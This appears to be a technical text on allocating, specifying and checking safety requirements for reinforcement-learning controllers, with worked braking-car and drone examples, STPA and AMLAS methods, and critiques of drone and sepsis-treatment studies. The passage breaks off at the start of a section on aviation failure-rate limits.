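# Safety requirements for a controller trained by reinforcement learning: allocation, specification and checking before deployment

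## Learned controllers and the language of safety requirements

A controller is the part of a machine that reads measurements and issues commands. For example, it may use distance and speed to set brake pressure, or temperature to set a valve position. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that turns measurements into commands. In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer finds the rule by trial and error. It tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score for each result, and shifts towards actions that lead to higher total scores. Proposed uses include driving, robotics and energy management. Some of these controllers can hurt people, so their makers have to show that the controllers are acceptably safe. To do that, the makers need the vocabulary of both safety engineering and RL.

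### The decision process and the policy

The standard model behind RL is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A small braking problem illustrates all five. A car moves at 16 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead. Once a second, the controller chooses either to coast, which keeps the speed constant, or to brake, which reduces it by 8 metres per second.

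The state is the description of the situation that the controller bases its choice on, here the pair (distance, speed), which starts at (40, 16). The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Coasting from (40, 16) always leads to (24, 16). Braking from (24, 16) might lead to (12, 8) with probability 0.99 and to (10, 12) with probability 0.01, when the tyres slip and the brakes have half their usual effect. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history adds nothing relevant to what comes next. Distance alone would fail this condition, because 24 metres is ample at 5 metres per second and much tighter at 16. Bista warns that if the state description leaves something out, the learner ends up solving a different problem from the intended one.

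The reward is the number the learner receives at each step. Suppose it is −1 for every second with the brake on, because passengers dislike braking, and −10 for a collision. The return adds up the rewards from now on, and shrinks later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ = 0.9 and we ignore tyre slip, coasting for one second and then braking for two stops the car 8 metres short of the obstacle, with a return of 0 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71. If the car never brakes, it hits the obstacle in the third second, and the return is −10 × 0.81 = −8.1.

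Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount factor γ as the assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. With steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 2 seconds. A collision five seconds away then adds only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of its nominal penalty to the return.

A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as giving each state a probability distribution over actions, so a policy may be partly random. Suppose a policy coasts at 40 metres, then at 24 metres brakes to a stop nine times in ten and otherwise coasts into the obstacle. Its expected return, the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes, is 0.9 × (−1.71) + 0.1 × (−8.1), or about −2.35. RL aims to find a policy with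 the highest expected return.

A table with one row per state could hold the policy for a problem this small. Real sensors produce far too many states for a table, so developers use a neural network, a function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Even a modest network for the braking car, with two inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output, has 4,417 weights. In the case study by Imrie and colleagues, a simulated wheeled vehicle must reach a goal, with 48 range-sensor readings as input and two wheel speeds as output. The RL component consists of the trained policy, the inputs it reads and the commands it issues, and is one part of a larger system.

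At the start of each training episode, the simulator puts the car at some distance and speed. The network takes the state as input and outputs an action, with some randomness added so that the learner also tries actions it does not currently rate highly. The simulator then computes the next state and the reward. These steps repeat until the car hits something or a time limit runs out, which ends the episode. In one common family of methods, the learning algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that actions followed by better-than-expected returns become more likely. Then the next episode starts. Imrie and colleagues planned an initial run of 500 episodes of at most 500 steps each, or up to 250,000 decisions. The learner is never given the correct action, which is how Bista distinguishes RL from supervised learning, where every training example comes with its answer.

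### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Safety engineers begin with what must not happen. Thomas (2013), in slides on the hazard analysis method STPA, defines a loss as an undesired or unplanned event that results in, for example, injury, property damage, pollution or a failed mission. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss "together with a particular set of worst-case environment conditions". For a car in traffic, the loss is a collision, and a hazard is being closer to the vehicle ahead than the distance needed to stop. Drivers can spend hours in that hazard and usually avoid a collision, because the vehicle ahead does not stop suddenly.

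The terms "loss" and "hazard" both describe the whole system. The Eclipse Foundation reproduces a tip from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) that losses should not refer to individual components or specific causes. The same applies to hazards as Thomas defines them. In a car, for example, a wrong output from a neural network creates a hazard only in combination with the brakes, the road and something to hit.

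Risk combines how likely harm is with how bad it is. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on safety terms, defines it as the expected severity of harm and traces this definition to De Moivre in 1711. If a hazard arises once in 10,000 hours of driving, one occurrence in twenty ends in a collision, and a collision does £200,000 of harm on average, the risk is 1/10,000 × 1/20 × £200,000, or £1 per hour of driving. A crash a hundred times worse and a hundred times rarer carries the same risk, which is one reason to set limits on particular hazards as well as on the total. *Definitions and Terminology* notes that most engineering notions of risk are based on hazards, with their likelihoods and severities.

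A system safety requirement is a condition that the whole system must meet so that a hazard never arises or stays rare enough. One example is that a car hits a stationary obstacle in no more than one approach in a million. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) list the performance of an existing system, published standards and the judgement of stakeholders as sources for the acceptable rate. Their method, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, was written mainly for supervised learning.

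Engineers then allocate all or part of the requirement to a component and restate that share so that somebody can build it and check it. The restated version, called a component safety requirement, can differ greatly from the original wording. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the image-recognition model, this becomes a requirement that no rectangle it draws be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. For the braking car, a component requirement might be that the RL component's commands stop the car at least 5 metres short of any obstacle that the sensor reports at 40 metres or more.

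No such requirement holds in all conditions, so engineers state the range of conditions in which they claim it holds, called the operating domain. This might be dry roads, speeds up to 16 metres per second and stationary obstacles. At that top speed, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road needs 16²/(2 × 8) = 16 metres to stop. On a wet road that halves the braking, it needs 32 metres. The policy that coasts for a second and then starts braking 24 metres from the obstacle therefore stops with 8 metres to spare on the dry road but crashes on the wet one.

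Verification is checking that the component meets its requirement, while validation is checking that the requirement is the right one. If the car will drive in the rain but the engineers described only dry roads, the policy can pass every verification test and still crash on a wet road. Hawkins and colleagues name two usual ways to validate a requirement: domain experts can review it, or engineers can simulate a system that meets it and observe the results. Neither method needs the learned policy, so engineers can discover the omission before training it.

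All of this goes into an assurance case, which Hawkins and colleagues call a safety case. This is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It should state the dry-road assumption plainly so that a reader who knows the local weather can object.

### Why "do not collide" is hard to pass down to a learned policy

A hand-written braking controller might measure speed and distance, compute the stopping distance v²/(2a), add a margin of 5 metres, and brake if the obstacle would be nearer than that by the next decision. Each step corresponds to part of the requirement. A reviewer can check the formula against physics and ask where the 5 metres came from. When a test fails, engineers can look for the faulty line of code. Hand-written software goes wrong too, but its engineers have refined the requirement into code through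 intermediate steps, and reviewers can inspect every step.

The 4,417 weights offer nothing comparable, because nobody specified the network's intermediate steps and so there is no list of them to check. The network may compute something like a stopping distance, or it may use a pattern that matches stopping distance at the speeds it met in training but differs from it at other speeds. Hawkins and colleagues observe that machine-learning developers often treat requirements as implicit in the data and find the vagueness convenient. They argue that this is inadequate for rare events, because developers must still show that the system controls the risk and need concrete requirements to do so.

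Judging the policy's choices one at a time does not recover the missing steps, because the same action in the same state can lead to meeting or violating the requirement, depending on what follows. If the braking car coasts at (40, 16) and brakes from the next second on, it stops in time. If it coasts again, it crashes. Judging each action by its outcome doesn't help either. If the car coasts twice, to 8 metres, and only then brakes, it still hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second, even though braking was the best action available.

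Coasting at (24, 16) is wrong whatever the car does next, since it will then be 8 metres away and need 16 to stop. Later methods build on this fact. But establishing it requires working through every possible continuation, with known brakes, a known road and an obstacle that stays put. The hand-written rule depends on the same reasoning about sequences, which an engineer did once, on paper, to produce a test that applies to a single moment. Imrie and colleagues point out that in RL the people involved usually do not know how states and actions relate, and rely on the learner to find out. They conclude that one should judge the sequence of steps rather than individual state-action pairs. They add that the RL component's requirements will therefore overlap with those of the system, and that the overlap will grow as the component controls more of the system.

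### Requirement, training signal and evidence

People often confuse three things: the requirements a controller must meet, the signal it receives in training, and the evidence about how the trained controller behaves. For example, "We penalised collisions" describes only the training signal, though it sounds like a claim about safety.

Editing the reward may change the policy, but it does not change the requirement that the car must not collide. If the collision penalty in the braking example is cut from 10 to 2, never braking scores −2 × 0.81 = −1.62, while the safe stop scores −1.71. A learner that optimises this reward perfectly will therefore learn to crash. Developers can also keep undesired events out of the reward and count them in a separate number, the cost, with a limit on it (control engineers use the same word for a reward with its sign reversed). The cost is still part of the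 training signal, so it influences what the learner searches for but does not establish how the trained policy behaves.

A high return is also not evidence of safety, even under the original penalty of 10. The policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of −2.35. A policy that always stops 8 metres short but keeps the brake on for one needless second afterwards has a return of −0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −2.44. The policy that never crashes therefore ranks below the one that sometimes does. To find out which is safer, someone has to count collisions or prove that there are none.

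The vehicle of Imrie and colleagues must also limit its time in certain unsafe zones. A hazard study suggested that a total of about 20 timesteps in the zones during a mission could put the cargo at substantial risk, so the requirement allows no more than 20. In training, the controller is rewarded for getting closer to the goal and penalised 0.1 for each step in a zone. In the developers' own 1,000 trials, the vehicle spent an average of 15.94 time units per mission in the zones. They took their test results as a sign that the policy met its requirements, but the average cannot show that it met this one, because the limit applies to each mission. If half the missions spent 2 timesteps in the zones and the other half spent 30, the average would be 16, but half the missions would break the requirement.

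## Finding the hazards that a learned policy can cause

The limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones came from a hazard study, in which engineers list the ways a system could cause harm and work out what each part must do to prevent it. One method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed and describes in a handbook with Thomas. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which need not involve a broken part. This makes it a natural candidate for learned policies, because a network can run without malfunctioning and still drive a car into an obstacle.

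### STPA on the braking car

The analysis starts with losses, hazards and system-level constraints. For the braking car, the hazard is again that the car is closer to the obstacle than its stopping distance, and the constraint is that it must never get that close. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) repeats a further criterion from Leveson and Thomas, that a hazard must not be a state the system normally has to be in to do its job. Moving at 16 metres per second is therefore not a hazard, because a car has to move to be useful.

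The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of which parts command which others and what information comes back. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) describe this structure as a controller that sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. Inside the controller, a control algorithm picks the action and a process model represents the controlled process. In the hand-written braking controller, the algorithm is the stopping-distance rule, and the process model includes the assumption that the brakes slow the car at 8 metres per second squared.

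For every control action, the analysts next look for contexts in which it would be unsafe. STPA offers four prompts, which give these results for the brake command:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The car coasts at 24 metres and 16 metres per second, and can no longer stop |
| Provided in the wrong context | The car brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
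| Too early or too late | Braking starts 8 metres from the obstacle, when the car needs 16 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car slows to 8 metres per second at 12 metres, then releases the brake for two seconds and hits the obstacle |

Loss scenarios explain how each unsafe action could occur. In one scenario, the speed sensor reads 12 metres per second when the true speed is 16. The hand-written rule computes a stopping distance of 9 metres and adds its 5-metre margin, for a total of 14 metres, but the car needs 16 metres to stop. In another, the road is wet and the brakes deliver half of what the process model assumes. Each scenario leads to a requirement, such as a limit on the sensor's error or a rule that the controller must assume weaker brakes in the rain.

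Most of this analysis can be done without knowing how the controller makes decisions. The losses and hazards concern the whole car, and the unsafe actions in the table follow from physics. The loss scenarios are harder to identify for a learned policy. An analyst reading the hand-written code can find the number 8 and ask what happens when it is wrong. A network with 4,417 weights may contain no such number, so the analyst has to run experiments to find out when the policy fails, then guess why.

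An older method, the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), has the same limitation. In the chemical industry, where it originated, analysts follow each flow of material through a plant and use a list of guidewords to ask how it could deviate from what the designers intended. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant called SHARD, which applies the guidewords omission, commission, early, late and incorrect to flows of information. Applying these guidewords to the brake command would produce much the same table. The main difference is that STPA diagrams show feedback loops, which lead the analyst to ask which of the controller's assumptions are wrong, while HAZOP follows flows from one activity to the next.

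### The network as one box

An analyst can draw an ordinary control structure for a system that contains a learned policy by treating the policy as a single box. Hobbs and colleagues did this for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network, trained by RL, flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The hazards they list include getting too close to another aircraft, losing control and leaving the permitted airspace. The network sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to a second box, called run time assurance, which alters any command that would break the separation or airspace limits. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time, and a separate monitor hands control to the pilot if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions.

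For the network's commands, they derived five requirements:

- Developers must train the network with penalties for breaking certain desirable limits and the monitor's limits, or use run time assurance during training, or both.
- If the network develops a fault, it must output a default value.
- The pilot must receive notice of any such fault.
- Engineers must identify and check the data to record, and establish whether the network has time to do its job and send them. If recording fails, the pilot or test engineer must receive an alert.
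- The network, the airframe and the run time assurance must share a clock.

Only the training requirement concerns what the policy has learned, and it governs how developers train the policy rather than how the policy flies. A network could satisfy it and still command a collision, just as the braking car could learn to crash when the penalty was too small. The requirement comes from an equally limited loss scenario, in which an unsafe command occurs because the training did not consider safety constraints. The requirements that directly forbid dangerous flight apply to the run time assurance, a backup that engineers can analyse separately. Hobbs and colleagues say their requirements are at an early research stage, and they leave the acceptable rates of missed and needless corrections to the design process.

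The desirable limits are more concrete. For example, when the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. A developer can turn this limit directly into a penalty.

Drawing the diagram also showed Hobbs and colleagues that the system around the network needed extra feedback signals, and a check that the wingman starts each test far enough from the lead aircraft and the airspace boundary to be able to avoid a violation. The braking car needs a similar check, because no policy can stop it in time if it starts 12 metres from the obstacle at 16 metres per second. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for spacecraft that manoeuvre close to one another, in which run time assurance bounds an RL controller.

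### Mission phases in place of a control structure

Senczyszyn and colleagues think that representing a learned policy as a single box leaves out too much detail. Analysts can examine a conventional drone's perception, path planning and motor control modules separately, but an RL policy may go straight from sensor readings to commands, and examining every possible state and action at once is intractable. Their method, RL-STPA, keeps STPA's losses, hazards and constraints but replaces the control structure with the phases of the mission.

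Developers train the policy on the whole mission, then test it on each phase separately. To find the phases, they can divide the mission by time, group states that produce similar activity inside the network, or ask experts. Analysts apply STPA's four prompts to each phase, then look for loss scenarios by disturbing the simulation and seeing what goes wrong. The proposed disturbances include noisy sensors, a view up to half blocked, commands that arrive up to five timesteps late, fog, and wind of up to 40 miles per hour (about 18 metres per second). Engineers use the results to restrict the conditions in which the policy may operate, and developers use them to change the reward or the training scenarios. They repeat the cycle until the policy meets the safety criteria.

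Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated quadrotor that delivers packages in a forest. The losses are injury to a person, property damage, damage to the drone and mission failure. The hazards are violating the minimum separation from obstacles, failing to reach the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. One system-level constraint requires the drone to keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. Another requires that any violation be detected and measures be taken to prevent a collision.

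They trained the policy for 20 million timesteps and divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts at a fixed distance from an obstacle and must reach a target on the other side. The four unsafe control actions are:

- The drone fails to avoid an obstacle that it is approaching.
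- It makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle.
- It manoeuvres too late to avoid the obstacle safely.
- It does not manoeuvre strongly enough to keep a safe distance.

These descriptions are less precise than the ones for the braking car, because "avoid the obstacle" is an analyst's label for part of the flight, not a command the network issues. When a drone clips a tree, someone has to judge from its path whether it turned too late or too weakly, and the list doesn't define either numerically.

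The wind tests gave these success rates:

| Wind | Speed (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Light breeze | 2.25 | 100% |
| Light wind | 4.5 | 95% |
| Medium wind | 9 | 55% |
| Heavy wind | 18 | 40% |

With three trees in a cluster and no wind, the policy succeeded in 90 per cent of flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute these failures, and most of those in medium wind, to manoeuvres of the wrong strength. Adding trees and wind therefore exposed weaknesses that a test with one tree in still air would have missed.

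Testing phases separately can miss other failures. In a real mission, the drone reaches a tree at whatever speed and angle the previous phase produced, but the test always starts it at the same distance. A policy might pass every phase test and still fail because one phase ends in a state that is a bad start for the next, as when the braking car arrives at 12 metres at 16 metres per second.

### Does the drone study support its conclusion?

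Senczyszyn and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second.

The drone violated the minimum separation even in the calm baseline, with one tree and no wind. They note that this did not lead to a loss scenario, but it is the first hazard on their list, and the 0.25-metre constraint exists to prevent it. A success rate of 100 per cent therefore cannot mean that every flight met the safety constraint. They do not report how often or by how much the drone came too close, or any test of the constraint that violations must be detected.

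The upper end of the supposedly safe range is also a problem, because one flight in twenty failed at 4.5 metres per second. If a drone had to pass ten such trees on a delivery, with an independent 95 per cent chance of getting past each one, it would get past all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

The number of flights is small too. Senczyszyn and colleagues report 20 flights each for the calm baseline, the three-tree test and the medium-wind test. They do not report the number for the other winds, but every rate is a multiple of 5 per cent, which is consistent with 20 flights. A policy that fails one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time, so even the perfect scores do not rule out a substantial failure rate.

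A more defensible reading is that the policy failed its separation requirement and that wind and clustered trees made the failure worse. If 0.25 metres is more than safety requires, the engineers should justify a smaller distance and test the policy against it.

In the feedback step, the developers addressed some of this by adding training stages with increasing wind, each 3 million timesteps long, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The 2026 paper omits the results for lack of space. Earlier slides by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, give one result, an increase in the success rate from 55 to 95 per cent after training with wind. They don't give the number of flights or the separation after retraining. The slides also conflict with the paper on the original policy. In the slides, the drone kept its minimum separation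 in the baseline, and the 55 per cent result is for "heavy" wind.

RLQP is a broader process that uses RL-STPA for hazard analysis. Its seven stages cover, in order, requirements, the simulator, reward and cost functions, training, evaluation, comparison of the trained policies, and their integration into the system. Use of the system then generates new requirements. The drone study shows why a policy should have to meet the original safety constraint to pass evaluation, because a drone can have an excellent success rate while breaking that constraint.

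### From hazard to requirement in sepsis treatment

Two earlier medical studies identified a hazard, changed the training to address it, and measured the effect. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the right target and the balance between the two treatments remain in dispute. Because of this uncertainty, researchers tried RL, using hospital records instead of a simulator.

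Jia and colleagues began with the clinical workflow, in which a doctor chooses a dose, sees the policy's recommendation and then makes the final decision. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers applied the SHARD guidewords to the delivery of vasopressors. Using "omission", they identified the hazard of a patient receiving no drug, and using "late", the hazard of a delay. Using "incorrect", they identified several hazards, including a sudden change between consecutive doses. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.

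The team worked backwards through the workflow and found 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose, from a kink in the drug line to test results for the wrong patient. Five of these concerned the design and training of the RL model, such as missing inputs or a poor reward. The main requirement for the model was that "Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice". Five more requirements covered its inputs, reward, training penalties, settings and patient data.

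To measure sudden changes, Jia and colleagues counted patients for whom the dose jumped by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step. Among 2,160 test patients, this happened to 60 (3 per cent) under the clinicians' recorded treatment and to 756 (35 per cent) under the original policy's recommendations. They then changed the training in two ways. They gave the policy an extra input, the change relative to the previous dose, because a policy can only learn to avoid sudden changes if its state carries information about both moments. They also added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

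λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty's weight is λ. A jump from no drug to the top dose band, whose median is 0.786, incurs a penalty of 0.036λ, while a jump to the band below, whose median is 0.27, incurs none. After retraining, the number of patients with a large jump fell to 170, or 8 per cent.

Jia and colleagues judge that the modified policy meets the requirement. But the requirement doesn't give a number for "close to", and 8 per cent is nearly three times the clinicians' rate. With a limit of 5 per cent, for example, the same result would have failed. The threshold also misses a large relative increase. Moving from the median of the lowest non-zero band to the median of the highest raises the dose almost twentyfold, from 0.04 to 0.786, but the difference of 0.746 is just below the limit.

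In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) specified hazards as numerical conditions. They studied the AI Clinician, an earlier RL system that assigns each patient to one of 750 states every four hours and suggests doses (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four scenarios, each covering a likely underdose or overdose. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure, a rough indicator of how much fluid is in the circulation.

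| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians took it in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure at most 55 mmHg and central venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Mean arterial pressure at least 75 mmHg, central venous pressure at least 15 mmHg and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

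Each scenario depends on one state and one action, so it can be written directly into the reward. The original reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Festor and colleagues added a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, a value they found by trial and error, and retrained the system.

Across 984,269 decision points, the clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained version recommended 18,929. The retrained version recommended 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians made, but the penalty accounts only for the reduction of about 6 per cent from the original version. These counts come from the training data, so they do not show how the policy would perform with new patients. Most decision points involved patients who met none of the four conditions. For patients who did meet one, the retrained version still chose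 the unsafe dose at least about one time in eight.

The labels are also uncertain. Clinicians may have had good reasons for some decisions that the scenarios count as unsafe, such as keeping blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that the data probably include some patients near the end of life, whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat. Training the policy to avoid every decision labelled unsafe could improve its safety score while making its treatment of some patients worse.

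Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) later studied the doctors who make the final decision. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, they put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a member of the research team playing the nurse. The physicians stopped 83 per cent of unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29 per cent of safe ones. Two junior physicians changed their minds and accepted an unsafe recommendation after the nurse argued for it. The researchers wrote all the recommendations, so these rates measure how well physicians catch unsafe doses, not how often a trained policy would suggest them.

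## Allocating a share of the system requirement to the learned component

Hazard analysis produces requirements on the whole system. Engineers then allocate each requirement by deciding which part of the system must meet it and, if the requirement is quantitative, working out how often that part may fail. In the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, the run time assurance keeps the aircraft apart, so the network's own requirements set no minimum distance. Without run time assurance, the network would have to keep that distance itself.

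### Allocation in AMLAS

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, divides allocation into two stages. Engineers first collect descriptions of the system's safety requirements, its operating environment, its architecture, and the role and interfaces of the learned component. They then use these descriptions to write a requirement that controls the component's contribution to each hazard.

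This allocated requirement must not depend on any learning technology or metric. For the braking car, it might be: "When the sensor reports a stationary obstacle at 40 metres or more, the braking component shall stop the car at least 5 metres short of it." Either a neural network or a hand-written rule could meet this requirement, so engineers can keep it if they later replace the network.

The learned component's share depends on the architecture, because other parts of the system may catch its mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues say that redundancy from conventional components can reduce the burden on the learned one, and that engineers should also take account of the people who supervise it. In the intensive care study by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, physicians failed to stop 17 per cent of unsafe recommendations. At that rate, if a hospital accepts one unsafe dose per 1,000 recommendations,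 the policy could make 1/0.17, or about 6, unsafe recommendations per 1,000. But Hawkins and colleagues also mention automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. If physicians who have used the system for a year stop only half of its unsafe recommendations, about 3 unsafe doses per 1,000 recommendations will reach patients.

In the second stage, engineers translate the allocated requirement into component requirements. Hawkins and colleagues say these must always cover both performance and robustness. Performance requirements state in numbers how well the component must do its job. Robustness requirements cover inputs that are similar but not identical to the training data, such as those caused by a flooded road or a faulty sensor. For the braking car, a performance requirement could cover every speed up to 16 metres per second on a dry road. A robustness requirement could specify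 the same 5-metre gap when the brake command arrives 0.1 seconds late.

The translation can go wrong, so engineers have to validate it. Suppose a simulated car only just meets the braking requirement, stopping exactly 5 metres short of the obstacle's reported position. If the sensor reports the obstacle 6 metres further away than it is, the car hits it, so the system fails even though the component has met its requirement. The engineers could make the policy leave a larger gap, or require that the sensor never overstate the distance by 5 metres or more. Hawkins and colleagues call the second a derived safety requirement, because it turns an unstated assumption into something that engineers must check.

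The AMLAS argument for the learned component assumes that the allocated requirement is correct and leaves the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system. A team could therefore follow every step and still build to the wrong number. AMLAS also gives little help with calculating the number. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) reviews the research on this problem. It concludes that neither AMLAS nor SACE, a companion method for whole autonomous systems, gives detailed guidance on how to write safety requirements for machine learning or trace them to the system's requirements. Hawkins is also the lead author of AMLAS.

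### How much of the requirement the policy inherits

In supervised learning, translating a system requirement into one for the learned component can change what the requirement is about. In one case, a requirement about pedestrians became one about rectangles in an image. Imrie and colleagues, who adapted AMLAS to RL, expect that the more control a policy has, the closer its requirements will stay to the system's. Their policy has complete control of its vehicle, so they give it the system's requirements unchanged.

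If a car is approaching a parked van and the policy controls both the brakes and the steering, the system requirement "do not hit the van" can be applied to the policy almost unchanged. The numerical limit still has to be stricter, because other faults also cause collisions. If the system may have at most one collision in a million approaches, and burst tyres and failed sensors cause one in four million, the policy can cause at most three in four million.

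Suppose the policy only steers, while another controller sets the speed. To get past the van, the car must move 2 metres sideways. With a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, this takes √(2 × 2/3), or about 1.15 seconds. In that time, the car travels 18 metres at 16 metres per second and 36 metres at 31 metres per second. If the sensor first reports the van at 24 metres, the policy can avoid it only at the lower speed. If a lorry occupies the next lane, steering cannot help at either speed.

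A workable requirement for this policy is: "If the speed is at most 16 metres per second and the next lane is clear, the steering commands shall take the car past any obstacle reported at 24 metres or more." A requirement simply not to collide would also make the policy responsible for the speed controller's errors. The two conditions lead to requirements on other parts of the system, which must limit the speed and brake when the next lane is occupied.

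The example supports Imrie and colleagues, but counting commands is the wrong way to measure control. On a motorway at constant speed, a steering policy controls only one of the car's two main commands, yet it alone determines whether the car drifts out of its lane. It therefore inherits almost all of the requirement to stay in the lane and only part of the requirement not to collide. Engineers have to judge the overlap separately for each hazard, by asking whether the policy could prevent that hazard if every other component worked correctly.

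### A budget for encounters

Suppose a delivery drone must keep a minimum distance from other aircraft, and engineers call any breach of it a loss of separation. The system requirement allows at most 10⁻⁵ losses per flight hour, or one in 100,000 hours. Failures of sensing and actuation (the motors and the electronics that drive them) account for 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This leaves the policy with:

10⁻⁵ − 3 × 10⁻⁶ = 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

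Most of the time there is no other aircraft nearby. An encounter begins when another aircraft is on course to breach the minimum distance unless the drone manoeuvres. If this happens 0.01 times an hour, or once in 100 hours, the policy's limit is:

7 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 7 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter

The policy may therefore lose separation in at most 7 of every 10,000 encounters. Perfect sensors and motors would raise that limit only to 10 in 10,000. If the policy cannot meet the higher limit, the engineers have to keep the drone away from busy airspace or add a backup, which needs its own calculation.

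The budget depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the hardware and the policy fail independently. Adding their failure probabilities does not require this, because the chance that at least one of two failures occurs is never more than the sum of their chances. But the sum omits any failure that needs both a hardware error and a policy error if neither team has counted it. Suppose the distance sensor has a small bias in 1 per cent of encounters. The sensor team does not count this as a failure, because the reading is within specification, and the policy team tests only with perfect readings. If the policy loses separation in a tenth of the biased encounters, this adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ losses per encounter, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. That uses up the limit for the whole system, but it appears in neither team's figures. The policy team could catch it by testing with realistic sensor errors.

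Encounters may not be independent either. A network with fixed weights responds the same way whenever it receives the same inputs. Suppose the policy always fails when an aircraft approaches from below and behind, which happens in 5 encounters out of 10,000 across the country. The policy meets its limit on average, but if one delivery route passes a gliding club and a tenth of the encounters there are of this kind, a drone on that route loses separation 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ times an hour, which is 100 times the system's limit. The requirement should therefore state whether the limit applies to the whole fleet or to every route.

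The encounter rate could also be wrong. If encounters happen 0.05 times an hour instead of 0.01, a policy that just meets its limit loses separation 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. Adding the hardware failures brings the system's failure rate to almost four times its limit, although the policy is no worse.

A policy that chooses its own route can change the encounter rate. If the reward favours short flights, the policy may learn to cut through busy airspace. Suppose this doubles the rate to 0.02 an hour, and the policy fails in 5 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters. The policy meets its per-encounter limit but loses separation 10⁻⁵ times an hour. With hardware failures added, the system is 30 per cent over its limit. Engineers can prevent this by also limiting the encounter rate, or by stating the policy's requirement in losses of separation per hour.

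Finally, the subtraction assumes that the list of causes is complete. If lost radio messages cause another 2 × 10⁻⁶ losses per hour, the policy's share falls to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. The policy can also cause a loss outside any encounter, by turning towards an aircraft that would have passed at a safe distance. Tests that consist only of encounters cannot reveal this. If the drone passes harmless traffic once an hour and turns into its path once in a million passes, these turns use up a seventh of the policy's original hourly share. Analysts can look for such causes before setting the budget by using STPA's prompt about commands given in the wrong context.

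### From a missed sign to a missed image

Aviation engineers traditionally divide numerical limits in this way only for hardware. For software, they instead set a level of rigour for the development process, with higher levels where a failure would be more severe. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) extends the numerical approach to a neural network.

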